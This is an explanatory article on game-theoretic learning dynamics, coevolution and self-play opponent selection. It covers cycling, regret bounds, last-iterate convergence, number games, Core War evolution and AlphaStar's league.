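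Real learners take discrete steps, which makes matters worse here just as it did for xy. The discrete form of multiplicative weights is

pₐ′ = pₐ exp(ηvₐ) / Z

where vₐ is the payoff of action a against the opponent's current mixture and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Bailey and Piliouras (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, proved that when the game has an interior equilibrium, the players move away from it and towards the boundary, where some probabilities are close to zero.

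When the learner plays rock-paper-scissors against a copy of itself, the three payoffs add up to zero, so each step divides the product of the three probabilities by Z³. The average payoff is also zero, and because the exponential curve bends upward, Z is greater than 1 unless all three payoffs are equal. They are equal only at the equilibrium, so from any other starting mixture of all three moves, the product keeps falling towards zero. The learner ends up playing almost pure rock, then paper, then scissors, much like the agent that jumped to a best response.

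*Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) proves that a stochastic version of the rule also converges to the boundary in every non-trivial two-player zero-sum game.

### Averages that settle

The same rules have a guarantee that sounds almost like the opposite. A player's regret is the average amount by which the best fixed strategy, chosen in hindsight, would have beaten what the player actually did. Let u be the first player's payoff, x̄ and ȳ the two players' strategies averaged over the whole run, and ū the average payoff that the first player received. The two regrets are then

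R₁ = max u(x, ȳ) − ū

R₂ = ū − min u(x̄, y)

with the maximum over all strategies x and the minimum over all strategies y. When the regrets are added together, ū disappears:

R₁ + R₂ = max u(x, ȳ) − min u(x̄, y)

The right-hand side is the total the players could gain by deviating from their average strategies, which is twice the exploitability of those averages. If both regrets go to zero, the averages approach equilibrium even if the current strategies do not. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* (2026) credits this connection to 1999 work by Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire.

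Mertikopoulos and colleagues show that in continuous time, regret after time t is at most Ω/t, where Ω is the gap between the largest and smallest values of the penalty. For an entropy penalty and three actions, Ω is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1. By time 100, the average strategy of the rock-paper-scissors learner therefore has an exploitability of at most 0.011, while the strategy it is playing at that moment can be more than ten times as exploitable. (In discrete time the worst-case bound falls more slowly, as 1/√t, and requires shrinking steps.)

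Fictitious play is an older rule with the same split between the average and the current strategy. Each player best-responds to the average of the opponent's past moves. George Brown proposed the rule in 1951, and Julia Robinson proved in the same year that the average strategies approach optimal play in two-player zero-sum games with finitely many strategies. Suppose a player starts with rock against a copy of itself and changes its move only when another becomes strictly better. It plays rock once, then paper 3 times, scissors 6 times, rock 9 times, paper 12 times, and so on, with each run three rounds longer than the last. The average approaches one third each, but its exploitability takes about 6,700 rounds to fall below 0.01 and stay there. By then the player is repeating the same move about 200 times in a row, and anyone who noticed could win every one of those rounds.

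In games that aren't zero-sum, even the average can fail to settle. In 1964, Lloyd Shapley constructed a variant of rock-paper-scissors in which a draw pays nothing to either side, a win pays 2 and a loss pays 1. If fictitious play starts from a win for one side, the players never draw again and cycle through the six other outcomes in a fixed order. Each outcome repeats for a run of rounds whose length grows in proportion to all the play before it, so the averages keep swinging too. The contest between an attacker and a chat assistant that also has to be useful isn't zero-sum either, so Robinson's theorem doesn't cover it.

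### Why an average is hard to use

A developer training a neural network wants to release the last iterate, which is the strategy the network has at the end of training. The theorems about averages don't guarantee anything about that strategy. *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games* (Perolat, Munos and colleagues, 2020) describes deep networks as inherently difficult to time-average.

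Averaging the networks' parameters, the obvious shortcut, doesn't average their behaviour. For example, a network with one parameter, w, might play heads with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ). If it spent the first half of training at w = 0 and the second at w = 10, it would play heads 50% of the time in the first half and almost 100% in the second, for an average of about 75%. But at the average parameter, w = 5, it would play heads 99.3% of the time.

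Two methods reproduce the average strategy more faithfully, but both take a lot of resources. A developer can save many snapshots and draw one at random before each game, which matches the average exactly if every version is saved. Or a second network can learn to imitate the record of past play. Neural Fictitious Self-Play does this, and Perolat and colleagues object that its two data sets were 600 and 2,000 times the size of the game it was learning. Data sets that large relative to the game are possible for miniature poker but not for much larger games.

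### Making the last iterate settle

Perolat and colleagues instead change the rewards so that the current strategy converges. Each player has a reference strategy μ and pays a penalty for departing from it:

rᵢ′ = rᵢ − τ log(πᵢ/μᵢ) + τ log(π₋ᵢ/μ₋ᵢ)

Here πᵢ is the probability that player i assigned to the action it took, μᵢ is the probability of that action under the reference, and the last term uses the corresponding probabilities for the opponent. τ sets the strength of the penalty. Whatever is subtracted from one player's reward is added to the other's, so the game remains zero-sum. With the penalty, the distance that used to stay constant shrinks until the players reach the equilibrium of the modified game.

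However, the modified game has a different equilibrium from the original. Perolat and colleagues show this with a version of matching pennies in which one of the two matches pays 10 instead of 1. At the true equilibrium, both players choose the low-paying side 11/13 of the time, or about 85%. With τ = 10 and a 50–50 reference, the formula gives a new equilibrium of about 43% for one player and 63% for the other. A weaker penalty shifts the equilibrium less but also damps the circling less.

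To solve this problem, the players repeat the process, using the equilibrium of each modified game as the reference for the next. Perolat and colleagues prove that these equilibria converge to the equilibrium of the original game.

The game xy shows why. Each player receives a penalty of τ/2 times the squared distance from its reference value, so the players spiral inward to a point whose distance from zero is τ/√(1 + τ²) times the reference's distance. With τ = 1, each round multiplies the distance by 0.71, and ten rounds leave about 3% of the starting distance. A smaller τ brings the players closer to zero in each round, but each round takes longer because the circling dies out more slowly.

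The guarantee covers two-player zero-sum games and some related classes, and it assumes that the players solve each modified game before the reference changes. Players that use neural networks can only approximate these solutions. The approach still scaled to the board game Stratego, where DeepMind used it to train its program DeepNash.

Much recent theory studies how fast the last iterate can converge when players know little. In the hardest version, each player sees only the payoff of its own last action (bandit feedback) and doesn't know the opponent's payoffs or moves. *The Harder Path* (2026) proves that no method in this setting can guarantee a last-iterate error that shrinks faster than T^(−1/4) after T rounds, whereas the average of the iterates can achieve T^(−1/2). Ignoring constants, reaching an error of 0.01 takes 10,000 rounds for the average and 100 million for the last iterate.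 The last iterate is slower because an equilibrium strategy can make all of the opponent's actions equally good, so as one player approaches it, the other's payoffs contain less and less information about which way to move.

Much of this slowdown disappears when each player can also see which action the opponent took. With that information, *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence* obtains a rate of T^(−1/2) for the last iterate.

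In another line of work, players play the average itself, so that it becomes the last iterate. *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with Õ(T^{-1/4}) Last-Iterate Convergence in Bilinear Saddle-Point Problems* (2026) describes a 2025 method by Cai and colleagues that does this in phases. An ordinary learning rule runs in the background, the player's moves stay close to the running average of that rule's outputs, and the payoffs from each phase feed back into the rule. The 2026 paper extends the method from probabilities to other convex sets of strategies. The approach is elegant when a strategy is a short list of numbers, but it requires computing the average, which is difficult with neural networks.

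The simplest setting is games like xy, where each player's payoff is linear in its own strategy. *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* (2026) notes that the best possible convergence rate is still unknown even for these games.

### Limits outside two-player zero-sum games

With more players, or with payoffs that don't sum to zero, there are more general obstacles to finding a rule that always reaches equilibrium. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, study what they call uncoupled rules, in which a player's next move depends on its own payoffs and on everyone's current strategies, but not on the other players' payoffs. Almost all practical learning rules are uncoupled, since a learner can observe its opponents' actions more easily than their payoffs.

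One of their examples has three players with two actions each. Player 1 wants to differ from player 2, player 2 from player 3, and player 3 from player 1. The only equilibrium is for everyone to play 50–50. A slight change to player 3's payoffs moves the equilibrium to a point where player 1 plays, say, 51–49 and the others still play 50–50. A rule that always converges must stand still there. Player 1 can't tell the two games apart, because its own payoffs are the same in both, so it must also stand still at that point in the original game. It therefore never corrects its own small deviations, and neither do the other two. Hart and Mas-Colell show that the equilibrium can't be stable without such corrections.

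The theorem shows that no smooth, deterministic, uncoupled rule in continuous time converges stably in every game of a family if the family includes all slight variations of such an example. It does not apply to two-player zero-sum games, because a player who knows its own payoffs also knows its opponent's. It also does not cover rules that use randomness and memory. A later paper by the same two economists, *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, shows that players who experiment at random and remember the last two rounds can reach a pure equilibrium whenever one exists. The paper describes such rules as search procedures, and searching at random is unlikely to be practical in a large game.

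*Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) drops the restriction on information. Its theorem applies even to rules that use every player's payoffs, provided that the rule is continuous and deterministic and depends only on the current strategies. The proof uses a two-player game with three actions per player, whose equilibria form a closed loop. The space of all strategy pairs is solid, and no continuous motion can bring every point of a solid region onto a ring, so some starting points never lead to an equilibrium. A version of the theorem holds for approximate equilibria, with errors of up to about 0.09 when payoffs run from 0 to 1. This version also covers a range of similar games, so it doesn't depend on exact payoffs.

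This result doesn't prove that learning can never find equilibria. In *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) explain that the exact version relies on the strictest of several definitions of convergence, under which the rule must treat all the equilibria on the loop alike. A looser definition allows a rule that works in every game, which is to choose one equilibrium in advance and move straight towards it. That requires knowing an equilibrium before learning starts, and computing one is believed to be intractable in general. Biggar and colleagues conjecture, but haven't proved, that any rule that always converges must be intractable to compute at each step. Neither the theorem nor the conjecture is a problem for two-player zero-sum games, because their equilibria form a convex set, which can't be a loop, and can be found efficiently.

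### From probabilities to network weights

A zero-sum game is easier to solve when the players adjust probabilities directly, because each player's expected payoff is linear in its own probabilities. A neural network's behaviour is not linear in its weights, so the problem is harder when a gradient method adjusts the weights instead. The method has many possible resting points, and there is no guarantee that any of them is an equilibrium.

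Hsieh and colleagues studied this harder problem for a broad class of methods that includes gradient play, extragradient and optimistic updates. They prove that with shrinking steps, all of these methods end up following the same continuous-time motion, so a cycle that attracts one can trap them all. Their simplest example adds a small term to xy:

f(x, y) = xy + ε(y²/2 − y⁴/4)

In continuous time, half the squared distance from the origin now changes at rate ε(y² − y⁴). Averaged over a circle of radius r, this is ε(r²/2 − 3r⁴/8), which is positive for small circles, negative for large ones, and zero at r² = 4/3. The players therefore approach a cycle of radius about 1.15, whether they start inside or outside it. Extragradient steps still pull inward, but this pull weakens as the steps shrink, so with small enough steps the added term outweighs it, however small ε is.

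In that example the players have no better point to reach, because the origin is no longer an equilibrium. A second example has a good solution near x = 0.08 and y = 0.4, and players who start close enough reach it. But an unstable cycle surrounds the solution and pushes away players who approach from outside, so they end up on another cycle farther out. Averaging doesn't help, because the average settles at a point that isn't a solution.

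These results rule out a general guarantee that the standard methods find a solution, or even a point where the gradient is zero. They don't imply that training usually fails, as Hsieh and colleagues note. But the lack of a general guarantee matters for safety claims. The guarantee for Self-RedTeam, which trains an attacking and a defending language model together, assumes that the two have reached equilibrium, and none of the theorems above establishes this for neural networks.

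In the late 2010s, the main test case for this theory was the generative adversarial network, or GAN, in which a generator network produces images and a discriminator network tries to distinguish them from real ones. *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (2018) simplifies the GAN to one parameter per network. All the real data sit at the point 0, the generator puts all its output at a point θ, and the discriminator scores a point z as ψz. The training objective is f(ψθ) plus a constant, for some smooth function f. Near the equilibrium θ = ψ = 0, this is proportional to ψθ, which is the game xy again.

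The paper proves that training on this "Dirac-GAN" does not converge even in continuous time. According to a survey from the same year, *Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)*, players who take turns settle into stable cycles around the equilibrium, as they do in xy. A penalty on the slope of the discriminator makes training converge. In the toy model the slope is ψ, so the penalty pulls ψ towards zero, acting like friction on a pendulum. The survey also reports a proof that a penalty of this kind makes full GANs converge if they start close enough to equilibrium and take small steps. Another popular gradient penalty, used in WGAN-GP, doesn't stop the cycling in the toy model.

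*Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks* (2016) shows similar behaviour in actual networks. The real data were points in eight clusters arranged in a circle. The generator put nearly all of its output on one cluster, moved to another when the discriminator learned to reject those samples, and kept rotating among the clusters. At any single moment, this cycling looks like mode collapse. The paper's remedy looks ahead, as extragradient does, by updating the generator against the discriminator as it would be after several more discriminator updates. With this change, the generator quickly spread its output over all eight clusters. The method also did better than one based on averaging over past training.

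Newer designs have not removed the underlying problem. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern GAN Baseline* (2025) uses a different training objective, which compares real and generated images in pairs. It proves that in the one-parameter model this objective produces the same motion as the original and also circles for ever without a regulariser. All of this evidence comes from toy problems. Hsieh and colleagues say it is an open question whether such cycles occur in full-scale GANs, where plotting two parameters would not reveal a circle.

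## Simulated evolution, where progress can be measured exactly

Nobody can plot the path of a network with millions of weights and look for circles. Researchers who work with simulated evolution avoid this difficulty by choosing problems where they can check how good a solution is independently of its results against opponents.

An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions, scores them, discards the worst, and refills the population with altered copies of the rest. Competitive coevolution uses two populations and scores each candidate by its results against members of the other.

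### Sorting networks and their parasites

The best-known early success involved sorting networks. A sorting network is a fixed list of comparisons, each of which looks at two positions in a sequence and swaps the numbers there if they are in the wrong order. Three comparisons are enough to sort three numbers: positions 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 1 and 2 again. Without the last comparison, the network sorts four of the six possible orders but fails on 2, 3, 1 and on 3, 2, 1.

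Hillis (1990), in *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, looked for the network that sorts 16 numbers with the fewest comparisons. The record was 65 in 1962, and its discoverers conjectured that nobody could do better. It fell to 63 in 1964 and to 60 in 1969. Progress is easy to verify because a network that sorts every sequence of zeros and ones also sorts everything else, so checking a 16-input network takes 2¹⁶, or 65,536, tests.

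Hillis first evolved networks without opponents. He kept a population of 65,536 networks for up to 5,000 generations, scored each on a random sample of test cases, and let the better half reproduce. He also started the networks with the 32 opening comparisons that most of the best known networks share. The best result had 65 comparisons.

He found two causes for the disappointing result. The population settled on a few decent designs that no small change could improve, and most of the tests had become so easy that good networks and slightly better ones both passed them. For example, a network that fails on 1% of inputs has an 86% chance of passing 15 random tests.

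Hillis then let the tests evolve too. Each "parasite" was a group of 10 to 20 test cases, which scored a point for every case that the network at the same place on a grid failed to sort. If many networks shared a flaw, tests that exposed it spread, so the more common a flaw became, the more it lowered a network's score. Runs without parasites tended to get stuck after a few hundred generations, but Hillis saw no such tendency with parasites even after tens of thousands. The best network evolved with parasites had 61 comparisons, one more than the record low. *Rules of Engagement* (Cartlidge, 2004) describes this as the first time coevolution had solved a practical problem.

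Hillis compares the best networks found and does not give the number of runs behind each. Evolving the tests also reduced the computation each generation needed, since a few hard cases replaced many easy ones, so some of the gain may come from longer runs. The problem also suited coevolution because it has a perfect defence, which many contests between attackers and defenders lack. A correct network passes every test that any parasite could contain, and the two populations can keep adapting to each other for a long time without putting such a network out of reach.

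### Number games

Watson and Pollack (2001), in *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate*, used three "number games" as a minimal model of coevolution. The players are just numbers, so an experimenter can see their true quality directly, but selection depends only on who beats whom. The three small games below, with figures chosen to be easy to work by hand, show how true quality can fail to rise.

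In the simplest game, each player is a row of 100 coins, and its value is the number of heads. The player with the higher value wins. A mutation picks one coin at random and tosses it again. For a player with 80 heads, this lowers the value 40% of the time and raises it 10% of the time, much as a random change to a good program is more likely to break it than to improve it.

Each mutation moves a player's value, on average, 1% of the way back towards 50. While the values in the two populations overlap, selection more than makes up for this, because a player with 62 heads beats more opponents than one with 60. But if one population reaches 80 while the other is still at 60, the first wins every contest. All members of a population then have the same score, so selection picks among them at random. With one mutation per generation, the two populations would average about 61 and 54 after 100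 generations. During this decline the scores stay at 100% and 0%, although both populations are getting worse. Eventually their ranges overlap, scores within each population begin to differ again, and both can climb until one pulls away again.

This is disengagement, and Cartlidge's remedy is to make the parasites less virulent. Parasites score highest for beating a moderate share of their opponents rather than all of them, so scores on the losing side still differ somewhat. Cartlidge reports that this worked better than the only competing methods known at the time.

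In the next game, each player has two numbers, and its true quality is their total. The players compare only the number in which they differ most, and the score is that difference. The smaller difference can't cancel the larger one, so the winner always has the higher total and the game is transitive.

Even so, selection can reward a loss of quality. A player with (5, 5) scores −7 against opponents who all have (12, 5), because the largest gap is in the first number. A mutant with (6, 3) improves the score to −6, although its total is 9 instead of 10. Another with (7, 1) scores −5 with a total of 8. The decline stops there if the opponents stay the same, because (8, −1) would be 6 behind in the second number and score −6. But selection doesn't maintain the opponents' second number either, since (13, 3) scores higher than (12, 5) against the original player. If the second number falls on both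 sides together, the scores don't stop the decline.

Researchers call this over-focusing. It is a form of narrow coverage that leads to forgetting, because players gradually lose skills that no current opponent tests. Watson and Pollack stress that strategies with several dimensions can make coevolution oscillate or fail even without a rock-paper-scissors relationship among the players.

The last game adds such a relationship by changing one word of the rule, so that the players compare the number in which they differ *least*, and the player with the higher value wins.

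| Contest | Gap in first number | Gap in second number | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 3) against (5, 5) | +1 | −2 | (6, 3), on the first |
| (4, 4) against (6, 3) | −2 | +1 | (4, 4), on the second |
| (5, 5) against (4, 4) | +1 | +1 | (5, 5), on either |

A learner that only has to beat its predecessor can go from (5, 5) to (6, 3) to (4, 4), while its total falls from 10 to 9 to 8. If it keeps repeating these two changes, it reaches (0, 0) ten steps after the start, even though every version beats the one before.

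### Reading a table of ancestral opponents

In most problems nobody can measure a player's true quality directly, so researchers usually use Cliff and Miller's table of results for current individuals against ancestral opponents. Each row is a generation and each column is an earlier opponent. Comparing neighbouring rows helps to distinguish cycling from forgetting. The following rows show the results of versions 7 and 8 of three imaginary learners against their own versions 1 to 6 (W for a win, L for a loss, D for a draw).

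| Learner | Version | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady progress | 7 | W | W | W | W | W | W |
| | 8 | W | W | W | W | W | W |
| Cycling through rock, paper, scissors | 7 | D | L | W | D | L | W |
| | 8 | W | D | L | W | D | L |
| Forgot how to answer an opening that versions 1 to 3 used | 7 | L | L | L | W | W | W |
| | 8 | L | L | L | W | W | W |

In the cycling rows, whether an opponent wins depends on how many versions back it is, so the pattern moves one column to the right with each new version and forms diagonal bands. With forgetting, whether an opponent wins depends on what it does, so the losses stay in the same columns and form a solid block that ends only if the learner regains the skill.

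Bands this regular require a learner that changes at a steady pace. Cartlidge and Bullock got them with rock-paper-scissors players that adjusted smoothly. They got the irregular tartan pattern when they replaced those players with small programs that choose each move based on the opponent's last one. A single mutation in such a program tends to change its behavior either not at all or a great deal, so the populations stayed the same for a while and then changed suddenly.

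To distinguish this cycling from the random drift that remains when selection is switched off, Cartlidge and Bullock looked at which moves the players made. They marked each generation in which the best player of one population mostly played rock, and each in which the best player of the other mostly played paper. With selection on, paper always followed rock, though on two of eight occasions paper also appeared without rock. With selection off, the two populations changed independently. The check is simple, but it requires knowing which move counters which, and that may be unknown in a complicated game.

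In generation 48 of the same experiment, the two populations disengaged completely, with every member of one playing scissors and every member of the other playing rock. A mutant that switched to rock could at least draw, so the losing population moved to rock instead of paper, which would have won. The brief loss of signal had disrupted the usual order of the cycle.

### Archives of past champions

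If the problem is that learners only have to beat their latest opponents, an obvious fix is to keep the old ones. Christopher Rosin and Richard Belew's "hall of fame" (1997) stores the best individual from every generation and draws training opponents from this archive at random. This is similar to fictitious play.

An archive would have stopped the slide from (5, 5) to (4, 4), since (4, 4) loses to the archived (5, 5). It also helps against disengagement, because a player that loses to every current opponent may still beat some of the old ones.

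Beating earlier versions doesn't guarantee that quality will rise. In the same game, (6, 3) beats (5, 5), and (7, 1) beats both. A learner could continue in this direction indefinitely, beating all its ancestors while its total kept falling. Playing an outside opponent can reveal this decline. For example, (4, 2) loses to (5, 5) and (6, 3) but beats (7, 1), because the gap between them is smaller in the second number, where (4, 2) is higher.

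The other drawback is the number of games required. If each candidate plays the whole archive, the number of games per generation grows as the run goes on, and the total over 10,000 generations is about 50 million for each place in the population. Drawing ten opponents at random reduces this to 100,000. But by the end of the run, the newest champion has only a 0.1% chance of being in the sample, and most of the training is spent on beating opponents that stopped being a challenge long ago.

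Nolfi and Pagliuca (2025), in *Global progress in competitive co-evolution*, compared four ways of handling this trade-off, using simulated robots that chase and flee:

- The plain archive draws ten past champions at random.
- A pruned archive holds up to 25,000 opponents and keeps those that do best on average against opponents from ten earlier phases of the run. Nolfi and Pagliuca tried different sizes and found that large archives worked best, so the scope for pruning was limited.
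- A shared archive collects champions from ten populations that evolve separately, which makes the opponents more varied.
- The "Generalist" method has no archive. It is the filter from Simione and Nolfi's earlier study, which checks changes against current opponents held back from training.

All four methods produced global progress in the long run, but they differed in speed and in how often they slipped back. The Generalist method did best. Nolfi and Pagliuca call it the only one to produce global progress "during evolution", presumably meaning steadily throughout the run and not just by its end. Going by their pseudocode, its checks against the held-back opponents add less than a tenth to the number of training contests, if each check takes one contest.

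The method's success suggests that the variety of the opponents matters more than their age. But variety alone is not enough. Nolfi and Pagliuca point out that randomly generated opponents are always new to the learner but never get stronger, so they can't teach it to beat strong ones.

### Digital Red Queen

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of an archive on a much richer problem, the programming game Core War, with a language model making the mutations. In Core War, which dates from 1984, two or more short programs called warriors run in the same circular memory, which typically has 8,000 cells. The simulator executes one instruction from each in turn. Any warrior can overwrite any cell, including those that hold its own code or an opponent's, and a process that reaches an invalid instruction stops. The last warrior running wins. Human players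 have written warriors that scatter invalid instructions across the memory, copy themselves to new places, or scan for opponents before attacking.

A run starts with one warrior. In each round, an evolutionary search looks for a new warrior that does well in battles against the last K champions, and the winner joins the line of champions for good. The fitness of warrior i in a battle between N warriors over T time steps is

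Fᵢ = Σₜ (N/T) · Aᵢ(t) / Σⱼ Aⱼ(t)

where Aᵢ(t) is 1 while warrior i is alive and 0 afterwards. The survivors at each step share a fixed reward, so a warrior gains both by lasting longer and by eliminating the others. If two warriors both survive to the end, each scores 1. If one kills the other halfway through, the scores are 1.5 and 0.5.

The language model, GPT-4.1 mini, writes new warriors and modifies existing ones. Larger models made no significant difference in preliminary tests. Within each round, the search sorts candidates by how many processes they start and how much memory they touch, and keeps the best of each group so that one early success can't take over the population. When Kumar and colleagues removed this sorting, the search did noticeably worse, especially in later rounds.

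As a baseline, they ran a single round against each of 294 human-written warriors, with 1,000 search steps per opponent. For 89.1% of the human warriors, at least one of the evolved programs could win. The average evolved program, however, defeated or tied only 27.9% of them. Each search had found an answer to its own opponent and not much else. (Warriors that the model wrote without any search beat 1.7% on average.)

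The main experiment consisted of 96 runs of many rounds, each starting from a different human warrior, for several values of K. Kumar and colleagues then tested the champions against 317 human warriors not used in training. They define a champion's generality as the share of these warriors it defeats or ties. They also counted rock-paper-scissors cycles of three warriors.

Raising K from 1 to 10 reduced the number of cycles by 77%. A reduction was expected, because with K = 10 a new champion trains against the same warriors that appear in the count. The figure therefore measures progress against earlier opponents and is little evidence of progress against new ones.

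Average generality rose over the rounds at every value of K, including K = 1, where each champion had to beat only its predecessor and cycles were common. The champions got better against other opponents overall, even while cycling among themselves.

The last number game shows how both can happen. The players (5, 5), (6, 3) and (4, 4) form a cycle. Adding ten to every number gives (15, 15), (16, 13) and (14, 14), which form the same cycle, but each of them beats all three of the originals. So a learner can keep cycling while it moves from one such set of players to a stronger one. It can also get worse without cycling, as in the sequence (5, 5), (6, 3) and (7, 1), which contains no cycle although the sum of the player's two numbers falls at every step. Counting cycles is therefore a poor way to measure progress.

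It's less clear why generality rose. Kumar and colleagues suggest that even a small, changing set of opponents creates pressure towards general solutions. But each round's search also starts from earlier champions, so later warriors have gone through many more rounds of improvement. Running the search for the same total time against one fixed opponent would show how much of the gain comes from the extra search.

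As the rounds went on, champions from separate runs also became more alike in their results against the 317 human warriors, although their code stayed as varied as before. Kumar and colleagues compare this to the separate evolution of eyes in mammals and insects. The effect is weak. It appears in statistics over all 96 runs but not in every individual run, and by their fitted curve, full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds. Champions also changed less and less within each run, but this is partly a result of the method, because one new opponent matters less when there are already many.

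A warrior with a high generality score may still be easy to exploit. One of the evolved champions defeated 80.13% of the human warriors and tied with another 4.4%, compared with an average of 27.9% for programs evolved against one opponent. But the baseline searches had found programs that beat nine out of ten human warriors, even though most of these programs did poorly against other opponents, so a search aimed at this champion might well beat it too. All of these results also come from Core War, where starting many processes is a good defence against almost any attack because an opponent has to stop every one of them. That may make general solutions easier to find than in games where each defence opens a new weakness.

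## Large game-playing systems and the choice of training opponents

Researchers who evolve small programs can try thousands of opponents, but training a program for StarCraft or Stratego can cost millions of dollars, so its developers have to be selective about which opponents it plays. The leading projects of 2017 to 2022 mostly kept old versions of their programs, and sometimes specialist attackers, as opponents. Since 2025, direct measurements of exploitability have cast doubt on whether such populations of opponents are necessary.

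### Rules for choosing opponents

Most of these projects used some form of the same loop:

1. Choose opponents from the saved versions.
2. Train the learner against them by reinforcement learning.
3. Save a frozen copy of the learner and return to step 1.

The rules below differ in how they carry out step 1.

| Rule | Opponents | Failure it addresses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest self | The newest version only | Disengagement, because both sides are equally strong | Cheapest, but nothing prevents cycling or forgetting |
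| Uniform | All saved versions, equally often | Cycling and forgetting | Most games go to opponents the learner already beats |
| Prioritised | All saved versions, with more games against those that beat the learner | Forgetting, and rare counter-strategies | Needs current win rates against every saved version |
| Nash response | The saved versions, in the proportions of their Nash equilibrium | Cycling | Needs results for every pair, and a long training run each round |
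| Rectified Nash response | For each agent in the equilibrium, only the members it beats or draws with | Narrow coverage | Needs several training runs each round, and leaves weaknesses alone |

The uniform rule is a form of fictitious play, and it has the same drawback as the hall of fame. To avoid wasting games on easy opponents, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, make an opponent's share of the games depend on p, the learner's win rate against it:

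share of B = f(p_B) / Σ f(p_C)

where the sum runs over all the candidate opponents C. Their default weight is f(p) = (1 − p)ᵏ, where a larger k concentrates the games on the hardest opponents. The table shows the result for three opponents with k = 2, next to a second weight that the same team uses for learners that are struggling.

| Learner's win rate | (1 − p)² | Share of games | p(1 − p) | Share of games |
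|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 1% | 0.09 | 18% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 28% | 0.25 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 71% | 0.16 | 32% |

The squared weight is most useful against a rare exploit. Suppose a learner beats 99 old versions 95% of the time but beats one exploiter only 10% of the time. Under the uniform rule, the exploiter gets 1% of the games. Raising the learner's win rate against it to 50% would raise the average win rate by only 0.4 percentage points, so this rule gives little reward for fixing the weakness. Under the prioritised rule, the exploiter gets 77% of the games.

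A learner may spend most of its games losing to opponents that are far too strong for it. The weight p(1 − p) avoids this by favouring opponents close to the learner's own level.

Other projects of the period chose past versions as opponents in simpler ways. Trapit Bansal and colleagues (2018) trained simulated robots against randomly chosen past versions of themselves. OpenAI Five (2019), which played the team video game Dota 2, trained against both its current and past versions. It beat a professional team and 99.4% of online players, although Vinyals and colleagues point out that some of the game's rules were simplified and only some of its characters were available.

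### Responding to an equilibrium

Double oracle, which found all three moves of rock-paper-scissors and then stopped, needs exact best responses and an exact table of results. In 2017, Marc Lanctot and colleagues adapted it to neural networks as policy-space response oracles (PSRO). PSRO uses reinforcement learning to approximate the best responses and estimates the table from sample games.

Both steps take a lot of computation. A population of 100 agents has 4,950 pairs, so at 1,000 games per pair, filling the table alone takes about 5 million games. The outcome is a mixture of agents, so a developer has to keep every network that is part of the equilibrium.

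*Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* uses the disc game to describe a further limitation. If rock, paper and scissors agents are all at distance 0.5 from the centre, an equal mixture of them is already an equilibrium of the whole game, so no response gains anything against it and the search stops. But a paper agent at distance 1 would beat that rock agent by twice the margin of the paper agent at 0.5. The mixture is enough for a developer who only wants a strategy that nobody can exploit, but the search has stopped too early for one who also wants to exploit weak opponents.

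The paper's alternative, rectified Nash response, trains each agent in the equilibrium only against the members it beats or draws with. In the disc game, an agent improves fastest against an opponent by moving at right angles to that opponent's direction from the centre. If rock trains against scissors, a move of 0.1 takes it outward to a distance of 0.59. If it trains against paper, a move of the same size takes it inward to 0.42 and makes it more like scissors. Training against all three equally doesn't move it, because the three effects cancel.

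Building on strengths makes the population more varied, but it can miss an obvious improvement. Suppose rock-paper-scissors had a fourth move that beat each of the other three 65% of the time, and that a win scored 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. The new move is the best response to an equal mixture of the three, so PSRO finds it. Under the rectified rule, rock trains only against rock and scissors, where it averages 0.5 points per game. The new move would average only 0.3, so rock stays as it is. Paper and scissors stay the same for the same reason, and the search never adds the move that beats all three. *Open-ended Learning* mentions a different risk, that the rule can fill the population with specialists whose tricks each work against only one opponent.

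The paper compared the rules in Colonel Blotto, with ten coins and three fields, and in a related continuous game. Each rule had the same training budget, not counting the work of filling in the tables. To compare two populations, the team had each play its best mixture against the other's. Rectified Nash response did best across a wide range of budgets. The uniform rule and the plain Nash response came next, with similar results, and self-play came last.

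Self-play was at a disadvantage, though, because it entered only its final agent. Any fixed division of ten coins loses to one that beats it by a coin on each of its two weakest fields, so an agent that always divides its coins the same way cannot do well in Blotto. When the team kept every version that self-play produced, self-play slightly outperformed the uniform rule and the plain Nash response in Blotto, but it still came last in the other game. Much of self-play's poor result in Blotto therefore came from discarding old versions rather than from the opponents it trained against.

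### AlphaStar's league

In StarCraft II, players gather resources and build armies in real time, and they see only what is near their own units. Each player picks one of three races, which have different units and buildings. AlphaStar first learned to imitate people from 971,000 recorded games. DeepMind then trained twelve agents at once in what it called a league:

- Three **main agents**, one for each race, were the players that DeepMind meant to keep. They played 35% of their games against the current main agents and 50% against all saved players under the prioritised rule. The other 15% went to past main agents that they could no longer beat and to past main exploiters.
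- Three **main exploiters** trained to beat the current main agents. An exploiter that won less than 20% of its games could practise on older versions, chosen with the weight p(1 − p). Once it beat all three main agents more than 70% of the time, or ran out of time, the league saved a copy and reset it to the imitation network.
- Six **league exploiters** played all saved players under the prioritised rule, looking for strategies that nobody in the league could beat. The league saved a copy when one beat every player more than 70% of the time or ran out of time, and then reset it with a probability of 25%.

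A main exploiter works like the trained-exploiter test, except that it runs throughout training and the main agents practise against the strategies it finds. It doesn't need to be a good all-round player, and resetting it makes it more likely to find a different weakness next time. Training took 44 days, with 32 of Google's specialised chips for each agent, and produced almost 900 saved players.

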